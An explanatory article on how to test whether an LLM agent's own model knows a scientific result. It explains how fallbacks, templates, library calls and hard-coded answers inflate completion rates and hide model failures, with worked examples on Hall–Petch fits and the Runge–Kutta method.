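# Removing fallback mechanisms when testing whether an LLM agent knows a scientific result

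## What the test asks and what counts as a fallback

A no-fallback test requires an AI agent's language model to produce a scientific result, such as an equation, an algorithm or a working simulation program, on its own. Agents can often finish a scientific task without this by relying on a stored formula, a ready-made routine or a half-written solution. A no-fallback test removes these aids and records a failure whenever the model fails, so a finished task is evidence of the model's own ability.

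*PhysAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns a written request, such as one for a plant bending in the wind, into a physics-based animation. The language model consults a "skill library" that holds the mathematical formula for every force the system supports, along with limits on its use. The model then writes a short structured file with the type of force and its parameter values, and ordinary code merges that file with the physical and spatial data the simulator needs. This design is sensible for making animations. Its designers hold that a language model alone has a poor grasp of continuous physical states and of the limits within which a simulation stays stable. But a realistic animation is hardly any evidence that the model can write down the physics of wind, because the model only chose a force and set its strength, while the formula came from the library.

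### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model takes in text and outputs text. By itself, it has no memory between calls and cannot act; it can only write a request for a tool. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and allows to act, for example by writing and running code. The scaffold is everything in the agent except the model: the prompts, tools, control code, checks and retries. Many papers call this the "harness". Some engineers use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions given to the model, and "harness" for the loop that calls it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, was prompted by an engineer's complaint that people at a 2026 conference all explained the words differently. The distinction doesn't matter here because the instructions can contain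 an answer as easily as the loop can.

Scaffolds vary widely. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 coding agents and found that the number of tools the model could call ranged from zero to 37, and that the control code ranged from a fixed sequence of steps to a tree search. Rombaut did not benchmark the agents, reasoning that a benchmark score mixes the scaffold's design with the model's ability. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise defines evaluating an agent as evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Evaluators cannot always inspect the scaffold, however. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) builds on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Rombaut had to leave out because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source.

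### One task, from prompt to accepted output

Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, built an agent that fits equations to materials data and deliberately removed its fallbacks. They print in full one run on the Hall–Petch relation, σ = σ₀ + k/√d, in which a metal's yield strength σ rises as the average diameter d of its crystal grains falls, and σ₀ and k are material constants. The data are 13 measurements on a magnesium alloy, and the model is GPT-5. Something other than the model could have supplied the answer at nearly every step, and did at some of them.

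1. The system prompt tells the model to fit the data "using the Hall-Petch equation". The name of the answer therefore comes from the scaffold. A more generous prompt could contain the equation too.
2. A tool loads the data file and reports the range of each column.
3. The model calls a tool named generate_function, which sends a fresh request to the language model for the equation. This is the decisive step. The same tool could just as well return a stored equation or fetch one from a paper, and the rest of the run would look the same.
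4. Another call to the model turns the equation into a line of MATLAB code. A scaffold could offer a code skeleton here with the formula already in place.
5. The scaffold tries the function on sample inputs. Other agents, on a failure, switch to a stored replacement. This one stops. (The paper is not quite consistent about how soon: one passage has the agent halt immediately, another has it retry first. A retry at least leaves the model as the only source.)
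6. A least-squares routine finds σ₀ = 38.46 and k = 9.48. The model contributed only the starting guesses, 90 and 10.
7. The scaffold computes the quality of the fit (R² = 0.95), draws plots, saves the results and reports the task as complete.

"Accepted" means accepted by the scaffold's own checks, which can be minimal. In step 2 the loading tool reported grain diameters between 0.00 and 0.02 micrometres, although the alloy's grains measured 3 to 23 micrometres. The file evidently listed the diameters in millimetres. No check caught the unit error, and it affected the final value of k.

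The scaffold contributed more in Alfred and Sundararaghavan's run on the Paris law, da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, which relates a fatigue crack's growth per load cycle to the range of stress intensity ΔK at its tip. The model supplied the equation itself. The law holds only in the middle stretch of the data, and one tool found that stretch by its slope, keeping 29 of 40 points. Another tool calculated first estimates of C and m, and its estimate of m, 3.2583, was already the final one. Alfred and Sundararaghavan credit the agents with recognising that they had to isolate the right stretch. That seems generous, because the agents' list of tools included one for exactly this purpose.

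### Templates, library calls, hard-coded answers and fallbacks

Three kinds of material can stand in for the model's own result.

- A template is a partly completed solution that the model only has to fill in or select. Example: an engineering agent retrieves a prototype of a bridge truss and enters new dimensions.
- A library call is a call to existing code that already contains the result under test. Example: the task is to write a Fourier transform, and the agent imports one from a numerical package.
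- A hard-coded answer is a value, formula or program that someone stored in advance and that the agent returns without working it out. Example: a tool returns σ₀ + k/√d whenever the task mentions Hall–Petch.

Whether a library call counts as a fallback depends on what the test measures. The least-squares routine in the Hall–Petch run contains no metallurgy, so it is acceptable when testing whether the model knows the equation, but not when testing whether the model can write a curve-fitting algorithm.

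A fallback is a path that supplies an output when the model's own output is missing or rejected. For example, after an agent's code fails three times, a rule-based program might write the code instead. In *VFEAgent*, Zhang, Lao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads an engineering drawing and writes a script for finite element analysis, the standard method for computing stresses in a structure by dividing it into small pieces. The scaffold checks the script, runs it and verifies the result. If there is an error, the model gets a fixed number of attempts to repair it. If these run out, a template engine converts the structured description of the drawing into a script by rule. In the published algorithm, the engine's result skips the verification that the model's scripts had to pass. The agent never used the fallback in the reported tests, so its perfect execution rate came from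 the model and its repair loop. Zhang and colleagues criticize template-filling as a normal mode of work, calling it "pseudo-modeling".

"Template", "library call" and "hard-coded answer" describe what stands in for the model, while "fallback" describes when it does so. PhysAgent's formula library is not strictly a fallback, because the model consults it from the start rather than after something fails. A no-fallback test still bars such a library, because the evaluator faces the same difficulty whether the formula arrives before or after the model has tried.

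### Why engineers build fallbacks, and why an evaluator may not want them

A product should keep working when a model call fails, and calls fail for many reasons unrelated to what the model knows. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used Google's Gemini to process research papers, retried failed calls up to five times and then switched to an OpenAI model. One stage needed the switch for 7 of 302 papers, five of them because the output was cut off. In another stage, a safety filter blocked one of 518 requests. Slow answers are another reason for a fallback. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026) describes a question-answering system that returns its main answer if it arrives within a time limit and a quicker consensus answer otherwise.

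Fallbacks can let an agent complete many more tasks. *LDP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for messages between agents, simulated four kinds of communication failure. Every task went through with a chain of fallbacks, though quality fell by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while only 35% went through under a rival protocol without the chain. The faults were in message formats, versions and timing, so the figures don't measure how fallbacks affect gaps in a model's knowledge, but they help explain why few engineers would ship an agent without a similar chain.

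Some designers go further and give the model less to do. Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, describes five days spent fitting small language models into a word-guessing game for phones. In the first design, the models invented whole puzzles, but they made errors such as producing words with the wrong number of letters. By the end, curated lists supplied the words, the model wrote only three short hints, and a deterministic fallback covered the cases in which it failed to write them. In scientific simulation, the reason for limiting the model's role is correctness as much as uptime. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) points out that a model's correction can break parts of a simulation input that already worked, and that a faulty set-up can run to completion without anyone noticing. It therefore assigns construction, calculation and checking to ordinary code wherever possible.

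These fallbacks are reasonable engineering, but they cause a problem when someone reads the agent's score as the model's. Alfred and Sundararaghavan say they do without fallbacks because a predefined template or library function helps an agent finish but may obscure what the underlying model can do. Three rates help separate the agent's performance from the model's. The completion rate is the share of tasks for which the whole agent delivers an accepted output, whichever part produced it. The unaided success rate is the share for which the model itself produces the accepted result under no-fallback rules. The trigger rate is the share for which a fallback supplies the final output; it was zero in the VFEAgent tests and 2.3% in the paper-processing stage of TutorCaseBench.

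### Three senses of knowing a result

A person who "knows" the Hall–Petch relation may be able to state it, rebuild a working version of it, or apply it to a new case. Both people and language models can have one of these abilities without the others.

Stating a result draws on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its trained weights without looking anything up. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests this knowledge with a "cold-recall probe". The probe gives the model the name of a quantity and its input variables, with their symbols, units and typical ranges, but no data or paper. The model has to write the standard formula as a Python function. Although the output is code, a one-line formula still only states the result. The probe takes five answers from each model for each task.

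Rebuilding a result requires more than reciting it. *WorldSolver* (2026) gives an agent the description of a physical phenomenon and fixed code that sets the initial state and runs and draws the simulation. The agent has to write the missing solver, a program that advances the physical state from each time step to the next. A model can recite the equations of fluid flow and still fail at this, because the equations alone don't provide a method for solving them.

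Applying a result to a new case is another distinct task. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) noted that models did well on problems that resemble textbook examples but might reproduce memorised solutions when a problem changed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in invented worlds with altered physical laws, which the models had to apply but did not have to remember. In the hardest world, the models made 60 quantitative predictions and never got the direction of a change wrong, but in 23 of them the size of the change followed from ordinary physics instead of the altered law. In a simpler world, where force equals mass times velocity, this happened in none of 45 predictions.

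A no-fallback test shows whether a model can state a result and rebuild it. It shows whether the model can apply the result only if the evaluator adds an unfamiliar case and leaves the model to work it out. The Hall–Petch run met neither condition, because the relation is in introductory textbooks and the least-squares routine applied it for the model. Textbook exposure is not a problem in a test of recall, where the model is supposed to have read the answer, but in a test of working something out it is contamination, the presence of test answers or their sources in the training data.

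Even when an agent only has to state a result, a weak check can miss errors. Alfred and Sundararaghavan also asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 for Kuhn's equation, which gives the energy gap of a chain-like molecule from its length. Both models left out a term. A wrong equation was supposed to halt the run, but both runs finished normally because the automatic check tested only whether the code ran and produced values in a plausible range.

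### Other uses of the word, and other names for the practice

"Fallback" has two further meanings in this literature. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) use "fallback behaviors" for the ways a model responds when it lacks the knowledge to continue, which include repeating itself, drifting into degenerate text and hallucinating plausible falsehoods. Stronger models tend towards hallucination. When Ivgi and colleagues asked for facts about invented people, the share of fabricated answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. These behaviours come from the model, so removing the scaffold's fallbacks doesn't prevent them. If anything, it exposes them, because no stored answer replaces a fabricated one.

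In "parametric fallback", an agent answers from memory when a tool fails. *SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature-search agent that wasted its first searches on a distracting part of the question, then looked for the right paper, failed to find the passage it needed and answered wrongly from memory. A no-fallback test is meant to prevent the reverse, in which the agent uses a tool in place of its memory.

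The practice has no settled name or founding paper. Alfred and Sundararaghavan write "no-fallback" in their list of tools. Elsewhere it appears as a rule that the agent must build something "from scratch", as restricted calls, as a ban on solvers, or as a semantic audit, which checks that the submitted code uses the required method as well as giving the right output. It also overlaps with ablation, the removal of one component to measure how the result changes; *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) has "component ablation" in its subtitle. Similar labels can have opposite aims. *REDSearcher* (2026) compares "tool-free" with "tool-enabled" runs, and Zheng and colleagues remove search tools to create a "closed-book" setting, but both treat what the model can recall as a baseline to subtract in order to show how much the tools contribute.

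## How a fallback hides a model's failure

In an agent with a fallback, a model's failure can appear in the log as a completed task. This happens in four steps.

1. The scaffold sends the task to the model. The model answers, or the call breaks off before an answer arrives.
2. A check rejects the answer, perhaps because the code crashes or the text has the wrong format. After a broken call there is nothing to check.
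3. The fallback supplies an output, such as a stored formula, another model's answer or a default value.
4. The scaffold accepts this output, sometimes without the check that the model's answer had to pass (as in VFEAgent), and logs the task as completed.

When a fallback supplies the output after a model fails, the log entry is identical to the one a successful model would have produced. Unless the scaffold also records where the output came from, nobody can tell later whether the model succeeded.

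### The arithmetic

Let p be the share of tasks that the model solves itself, t the trigger rate, and f the share of triggered tasks on which the scaffold accepts the fallback's output. The completion rate is then

C = p + t × f

Here are two invented models in the same agent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the model (p) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Fallback triggered (t) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
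| Fallback accepted when triggered (f) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Added by the fallback (t × f) | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Completion rate (C) | 0.85 | 0.88 |

On the remaining 10% of tasks, neither the model nor the fallback produces anything, for example because the run hits a time limit. Model B solves 30 percentage points more tasks than model A, but its completion rate is only 3 points higher.

The gap shrinks because the fallback handles more of the weaker model's tasks. If u is the share of tasks on which neither source returns anything, then t = 1 − u − p, and the formula becomes C = (1 − f) × p + (1 − u) × f. The model's ability affects C only through (1 − f) × p. With f = 0.90, any difference in p between two models shrinks to a tenth of its size, and with u = 0.10, a model that solved nothing would still score 0.81. With a perfect fallback, every model would get the same score, 1 − u.

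This assumes the fallback works equally well for both models, which is doubtful. Model B fails on fewer tasks, and those are probably the harder ones, where a template is also more likely to fail. If f were 0.70 for model B, its completion rate would be 0.84, which is lower than the weaker model's.

Readers can't work out how often a model succeeded without the fallback from the completion rate C alone. A completion rate of 0.85 fits model A, but it also fits a model that solved 85% of the tasks without needing the fallback. Readers also need the trigger rate, which is hard to guess. In *REASONING COMPILER* (2025), which uses language models to optimise code, it ranged from 0% to 17.2% depending on the model.

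### Wrong answers that pass and right answers that don't

The formula counts every accepted answer as correct. Let w be the share of tasks on which the model's answer is wrong but passes the check, and e the share on which its answer is right but the scaffold rejects or replaces it. The model's true share of correct answers is then p − w + e.

*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) shows how large w can get. Its agent sets up heat-flow simulations by choosing parameters for a fixed solver. Ten of the test tasks involved three fictional materials, whose properties were only in the agent's database. With the database removed, the agent still completed all ten tasks, using properties the model made up. One material, "Pyrathane", conducts heat at 312 watts per metre-kelvin, but the model's values ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. In one simulation this made the peak temperature 949 kelvin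 too high. In three of the seven cases the researchers reran with the true properties, however, the output didn't change, because the final temperatures in those problems don't depend on the material. Even comparing the output with a reference solution would have missed the error in those cases.

A good numerical fit can also hide a model's failure. Alfred and Sundararaghavan obtained incomplete versions of Kuhn's equation from both GPT-4 and GPT-5. The complete equation had an R² of 0.9770. GPT-4's version was missing more than GPT-5's but fitted the data slightly better (R² of 0.9764 against 0.9712), so choosing between the two recalled equations by fit would have selected the less complete one.

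Sometimes the check tests almost nothing about the answer. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes an incident in which a model returned one fluent paragraph for a 30-paragraph passage. The software counted any non-empty output as a success, so repeated manual retries didn't help, and the saved translation had 600 paragraphs where the source had 629.

The opposite error, rejecting a right answer, often comes from the parser, the code that extracts the answer from the model's text. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) retrained a small model to classify security logs. The model wrote "Threat Type" where the parser expected "THREAT_TYPE", and the parser discarded every threat label without raising an error. Measured accuracy was 0%, but it rose to 76% when a more tolerant parser was used on the same 50 outputs. The second parser also merged fine-grained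 labels into broader ones, so the field name may not account for the whole difference. The experiment had no fallback, but one would have replaced 38 correct answers, and its trigger rate would have made the model appear to know nothing.

Bad parsing can also change how models rank. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort news articles by topic, and a faulty parser badly understated the results of Llama 3.3 70B. After they corrected the parser, Llama had the best score of the five on prompts without worked examples.

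### A pipeline that ran without its model

The clearest documented case of a hidden failure is in *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that decides appeals over liability for damaged parcels at a large Chinese logistics carrier. About nine layers of Python rules approve or reject appeals, and a language model was supposed to handle the cases the rules left open, so the model was itself the fallback.

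According to the system's documentation, the model handled under 1% of cases. Zha and colleagues measured the share and found that it was 0%, because a rule that ran just before the model approved every case the earlier rules had left undecided. The documented figure described an older version, in which that rule came after the model.

They then switched the rule off to see whether the model (Claude Opus 4.6) would improve the decisions. The pipeline sent the model 13.5% of the roughly 1,000 cases in the main benchmark, but every call failed with HTTP 502, a server error, because a company proxy was blocking the connection. After each failed call, the pipeline approved the appeal, just as the disabled rule would have done. Accuracy hardly changed, and the model seemed harmless. The results looked normal because approval is the right decision in about three quarters of cases.

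With the proxy out of the way, the model made things worse on all three test sets:

| Test set | Rules only | With the model | Cases sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 79.6% | 78.6% | 13.3% |
| Held-out cases | 77.3% | 74.4% | 15.6% |
| Most recent week | 76.8% | 72.5% | 19.7% |

The model rejected too many appeals. On cases that nobody had used to tune the rules, wrong rejections rose from 59 to 140.

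On the main benchmark, the scores with a working model and with a total model outage differed by about one point, or some ten cases. That difference was too small to reveal the outage. Zha and colleagues had to reconstruct what had happened from the reason the pipeline attached to each decision, because their benchmark script didn't log model calls. A reason that matched none of the 33 known rule templates had to come from the model. One fixed phrase marked a failed call, and another marked a rejection by the model that a later rule had overturned. The shares in the table's last column add up all three kinds of reason, so they count attempts to use the model, including those that didn't affect the outcome.

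### A default label that hurt

The outage in the parcel system barely changed the score, but a fallback can also lower a score. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran and Dinh, 2026) describes an entry in a competition where programs classify how politicians evade interview questions. The nine labels include "Dodging", "Deflection" and, for a straight answer, "Explicit". The entry's code looked for a label in the model's output in three ways and, if all three failed, assigned "Explicit", the most common label in the training data.

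With one version of the model Qwen3-32B, this happened on 117 of 308 test cases, or 37.99%. The version scored 0.0734 on macro F1, a measure that combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels with equal weight. That is close to nothing: a program that always answered "Explicit" would score about 0.05. When Tran and Dinh turned on the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, the default was never needed in a sample of 100 cases, and the score rose to 0.2362. (This was a diagnostic run. The system they submitted to the competition scored 0.56.)

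Labelling unreadable outputs "Explicit" by default may have contributed to the model's poor F1 score. The default could only have raised plain accuracy, since an unreadable output would otherwise count as wrong and about 30% of the test cases really are "Explicit". But F1 also penalises assigning a label to the wrong cases. If unreadable outputs were equally likely for every label, around 70% of the defaults would be wrong, diluting any correct "Explicit" answers the model gave. The fallback lowers F1 when this effect outweighs the gain from defaults that happen to be right. The paper warns that the default may have inflated a smaller model's "Explicit" results, and that it made the 32B version look worse than a version with stable formatting.

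Tran and Dinh attribute the low score to the formatting failures, but these can't fully explain it. Losing 38% of the answers evenly would cut a label's F1 by at most about 38%, from 0.236 to roughly 0.146, which is twice the score they measured. The readable answers were probably worse too, although a sample of 100 is too small to confirm this.

Leaving unreadable outputs out of the calculation can also inflate a model's accuracy. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested models on statements in which a changed number had made a true claim false. The parser could read only 175 of the untuned model's 717 answers. The model got 73.71% of those right, but its accuracy was 17.99% when the unreadable answers were counted as errors.

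### When the provider swaps the model

An evaluator can remove every fallback from the scaffold and still get answers from the wrong model, because the company that serves the model may have its own fallback. Claude Fable 5 came back online on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter that diverted prompts resembling security work. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who called the model directly got a refusal and could choose whether to have Opus retry the prompt.

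*Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes how a fallback affected one debugging benchmark. The score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and people concluded that the model had got worse. But only three of the twelve tasks had reached the model. The fallback had diverted the other nine, and the benchmark gave each of those a zero.

Other evaluators let Opus answer, which produces the opposite error. Kilo, a coding-tools company, found that Opus had handled 861 of the 5,408 steps in its test, about one in six. In 53 sessions, Fable handled no steps. Kilo says its tasks were unusually likely to trigger the filter. Fable's score does not estimate p if it includes Opus's work from those sessions, or if it counts questions Fable never received as wrong answers.

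### What the log has to contain

Service metrics can look normal even when a model has failed. *CascadeLedger* (2026) studied systems in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over harder requests. When the larger model was unavailable, up to 61% of requests involved a failure, depending on the policy for handing requests over, yet at least 99% still got an answer. The best policy's task score dropped from 0.72 to 0.66, but someone who saw only the lower score could have attributed it to a weaker model or harder questions.

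The most useful field to record is the origin of each final output: the model under test, another model, a rule, a template or a default. If the log also records whether the scaffold accepted each output, p, t and f can be counted directly. Yu's translation system attaches this information to every finished text so that the last-resort service's machine translation isn't mistaken for the language model's. It helps to store the origin next to the answer. Claude Code logged the switch to Opus as a separate event, and evaluators had to search for it.

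A second field should record why the model's own answer wasn't used, since a network fault isn't evidence of what the model knows. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) separates network faults from failures in the model's response. After a network error or timeout, the program may resend the same request once. It doesn't retry after a refusal, a cut-off answer or unreadable text, but assigns a default value, flags the case and keeps it in the results. *TutorCaseBench* also records the cause of each switch to its backup model.

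Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response, with "refusal" in a field called stop_reason, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. According to the documentation for Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the provider no longer reports which category of refusal the original model gave once a fallback takes over, so the reason for the refusal can be lost.

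The log should also keep the model's raw text. Garware and Zisad had kept theirs, so they could score the same outputs twice and find the correct answers that their parser had thrown away. Tran and Dinh give default rates for only one of their models, because a full count would have required reprocessing all the stored outputs. Counting defaults during the original run would have avoided this.

The log should also record each attempt separately. In *PDE-Agents*, the logger copied the latest run number into every earlier step of a task, so a task that took several attempts looked as if it had succeeded on the first. The researchers counted calls to the simulator instead and found that 85.4% of tasks had succeeded on the first try. They compare this with a final success rate of 97.8%, but that rate is for simulation runs. The final rate for tasks was 95.7%.

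Finally, the log should include the exact formula or code that produced the result. Alfred and Sundararaghavan had GPT-4 supply Kuhn's equation twice, once from memory and once from a paper. The two equations differ, yet the reported fits are identical to the last digit. GPT-5 recalled the same equation that GPT-4 took from the paper, but its fit to the same data was different, which shouldn't be possible with only one constant to adjust. Perhaps someone copied the wrong numbers into Alfred and Sundararaghavan's paper, or perhaps the agent fitted the remembered equation when it was supposed to use the published one. A log of the code that ran would show which of these happened.

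## What banning templates, library calls and hard-coded answers removes

Banning an aid before a run forces the model to produce the missing piece itself or fail, whereas a log shows afterwards which part of the agent produced the answer. How much the model has to produce depends on the aid, as a small mathematical example shows.

### A method small enough to check by hand

The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method is a standard way to solve a differential equation y′ = f(t, y) numerically. To advance y by a time step h, it calculates four slopes and averages them:

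- k₁ = f(t, y)
- k₂ = f(t + h/2, y + h·k₁/2)
- k₃ = f(t + h/2, y + h·k₂/2)
- k₄ = f(t + h, y + h·k₃)
- new y = y + h·(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)/6

One slope comes from the start of the step, two from the middle and one from the end, weighted 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 in the average. For y′ = y with y(0) = 1 and h = 0.1, the slopes are 1, 1.05, 1.0525 and 1.10525, and the new value is 1.1051708. The exact value is 1.1051709. Euler's method, the simplest alternative, uses only the first slope and gives 1.1.

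Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model knows the Runge–Kutta method. An agent could pass without that knowledge by calling a ready-made solver, filling in the weights of a step function that someone else wrote, or silently switching to Euler's method when the model's code crashes.

### Library calls

SciPy, a widely used Python package of scientific routines, has a function called solve_ivp that solves such equations in one line. Its default method is closely related to the one under test. To use it, a model only needs the function's name, f, the starting value and the interval. Without it, the model has to know how many slopes to take, where to take them and how to weight them, and write the loop that repeats the step.

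The ban need not cover a Python interpreter, ordinary arithmetic or NumPy arrays, because none of these contains a method for solving differential equations. An interpreter lets the model run its code and correct mistakes. That suits a test of whether the model can rebuild the method, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what the model can recall at the first attempt.

Evaluators often write the rule as a list of allowed packages, which is easy to enforce, but an allowed package may contain the answer. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that improves a Python program by forming and testing hypotheses. Its code may import NumPy, SciPy and most of Python's standard library, but may not use files, the network or system calls. In a Runge–Kutta test, this list would permit SciPy's solve_ivp. The agent could also look things up while writing the code, although the code had no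 network access. It made 3 to 14 outside research calls per run on average, mostly for standard algorithms and for the known DNA patterns that the benchmark's proteins bind to. A test of parametric knowledge would have to restrict the agent as well as its code.

Which routines to ban depends on the result under test, as with the least-squares routine in the Hall–Petch run. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) reports four weeks of work with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex on a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many of a set of logical conditions as possible. The researchers supplied about 30 papers but consulted no existing solver's code, so they tested whether the models could turn published ideas into a program rather than what the models remembered. The baseline version of the solver runs the generated algorithm without outside optimisation programs. Two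 other versions also briefly run SCIP and CP-SAT, two established optimisation programs, on each problem.

Together, the three versions solved 9 problems that a leading hand-built solver had missed. Two of the versions call SCIP and CP-SAT, so this figure doesn't measure what the generated algorithm achieved alone. Even the baseline calls a SAT solver, which determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. That is acceptable in a test of MaxSAT, because a SAT solver contains no method for finding the largest satisfiable set, but the same call would supply the answer if the task were to write a SAT solver.

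*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models solve combinatorial problems with and without a constraint solver. Three models wrote programs for 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers, and the programs ran on 2,565 instances of these problems with a limit of 256 seconds each. In one condition, the model could use only Python's standard library and had to design the search itself. In the other two, it described the problem's variables and constraints, either in Python or in MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language, and the CP-SAT solver did the searching. The table gives the share of instances solved correctly when the models were prompted only to write a correct solver.

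| Model | Standard library only | CP-SAT through Python | CP-SAT through MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% | 43.9% | 30.0% |

With the solver banned, models scored 7 to 15 percentage points lower than with CP-SAT through Python. But GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini did better with no solver than with CP-SAT through MiniZinc. The effect of a ban therefore depends on how the model would otherwise have called the solver, and how well it can use that interface.

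The conditions also tested different abilities. With CP-SAT available, the model's main task was to translate the problem correctly. Wang and colleagues examined the largest group of wrong answers from the Python version, covering twelve problems, and traced every one to a mistranslation, often a dropped condition. Without CP-SAT, the model had to invent a search procedure, and its programs sometimes returned a valid schedule or packing that wasn't the best one, which almost never happened with CP-SAT. Of the answers GPT-5.3-Codex's programs returned, about 19% were wrong without the solver and 11% with CP-SAT through Python.

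The standard-library rule also meant that a correct but slow algorithm counted as a failure. Plain Python is much slower than CP-SAT's compiled code, and most of the instances without an answer had run out of time. A fairer test of knowledge would allow fast numerical arrays where they help, or score the programs on instances small enough for plain Python.

### Templates

A template for the Runge–Kutta test might contain the four slope formulas and leave blanks for the four weights. This looks demanding, because the weights are hard to guess. But the slope formulas are most of the method, and they are enough to work out the rest. For y′ = y, one step should reproduce the exact solution e^h = 1 + h + h²/2 + h³/6 + h⁴/24 + … up to the h⁴ term. With the slopes already in place, that gives four equations for the weights:

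- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1
- w₂/2 + w₃/2 + w₄ = 1/2
- w₃/4 + w₄/2 = 1/6
- w₄/4 = 1/24

A model that had never seen the method could solve them from the bottom up to get w₄ = 1/6, w₃ = 1/3, w₂ = 1/3 and w₁ = 1/6.

It could also guess the weights. Four weights of 1/4 give 1.1051938, which is off by 0.002%. Any four nonnegative weights that add up to 1 give a result within 0.5% of the exact value on this step, so a test with a 1% tolerance would pass them all.

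Without the template, the model also has to decide where to take the slopes, and more than one choice is correct. Infinitely many fourth-order methods use four slopes, and on y′ = y they all give the same value, 1.1051708. An evaluator who wants the classical version has to name it in the task and check it on a more complex equation, such as y′ = t − y². That equation would also reveal a slope taken at the wrong time, which y′ = y can't do because it doesn't contain t.

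A ban on templates should still leave the model with the form of the answer: the function's name, the order of its inputs and what it must return. Ho and Li (2026) show how much this can matter in *A Protocol-Guided LLM Agent for Quantum Program Synthesis and Execution*. They had four models write quantum circuits for three tasks: finding the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule, dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and telling coats from shirts in small images. Each model attempted each task ten times with a guidance file and ten times without, with everything else the same, including a limit of five submissions. The guidance contained no finished circuits, gate sequences, tuned parameters or expected answers, yet it raised the completion rate from 80.0% to 99.2%.

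Much of the difference came from formatting. Every program had to declare two fields, APPLICATION and PROBLEM, but only the guidance listed the permitted values. Without the guidance, none of the 120 first submissions passed. In 87 of them, the checker didn't support the APPLICATION value, and in 81, the PROBLEM field had the wrong data type. These errors don't measure knowledge of quantum computing. The models had to work out the format from error messages, so an evaluator who withholds the format along with the template is partly testing how well a model does that.

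The guidance also contained hints about substance, such as requiring a circuit that could represent correlations between electrons for the hydrogen task. A comparable hint in the Runge–Kutta test would tell the model to combine several slopes. With the guidance, the number of hydrogen runs that reached the accuracy chemists need rose from 16 to 29 out of 40, while the quality of valid answers to the network task hardly changed. Ho and Li can't say how much of the gain came from the hints, because the same file contained both the hints and the format. Giving every run the format and only half of them the hints would have separated the two effects.

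Complete guidance didn't ensure a meaningful circuit, either. On the image task, the model Qwen3.6-35B submitted the same circuit in all ten guided runs. The circuit passed the automatic checks, but it made all images look identical, so it couldn't distinguish a coat from a shirt.

A model can still use a template it remembers when the prompt doesn't include one. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave models exact mathematical statements of problems in operations research, such as when to reorder stock, and a Python sandbox, but no hints about what a good solution looks like. In one condition, the model had to return an algorithm for a whole class of problems before seeing the test instances. In all ten classes, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on average came within 0.1% of the best benchmark method or beat it. In the cases that Baek examined closely, it had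 adapted and tuned known methods. For one type of queueing network, it used a variant of a rule published in 2005. Adapting known methods is acceptable in a test of whether a model knows how to solve such problems, but it isn't evidence that the model can invent a new kind of solution.

### Hard-coded answers

In the Runge–Kutta test, the scaffold contains a complete, hard-coded Euler routine. When the model's code crashes, the scaffold runs this routine and reports success. The result, 1.1, is off by about 0.5% and passes a 1% tolerance. If the routine is banned, the crash ends the task and counts as a failure.

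Euler's method would fail a stricter tolerance on this step, but the right tolerance depends on the step size and the length of the interval. If the agent continues to t = 1 in steps of 0.1, Euler's error grows to 4.6%, which exceeds the 1% tolerance. With steps of 0.01, the error at t = 1 is 0.5%, so Euler's method passes again.

A better check is to halve the step over a fixed interval and see how fast the error shrinks, because the rate is a property of the method. Here are the errors at t = 1:

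| Step size | Runge–Kutta | Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000021 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.00000014 | 0.065 |
| Reduction in error | about 15-fold | about 1.9-fold |

With smaller steps, the reductions approach 16-fold and 2-fold. The version with four equal weights would show a 4-fold reduction. A stored copy of the exact solution would show essentially no error at either step size. A single call to solve_ivp would show little change in error, because that function chooses its own steps.

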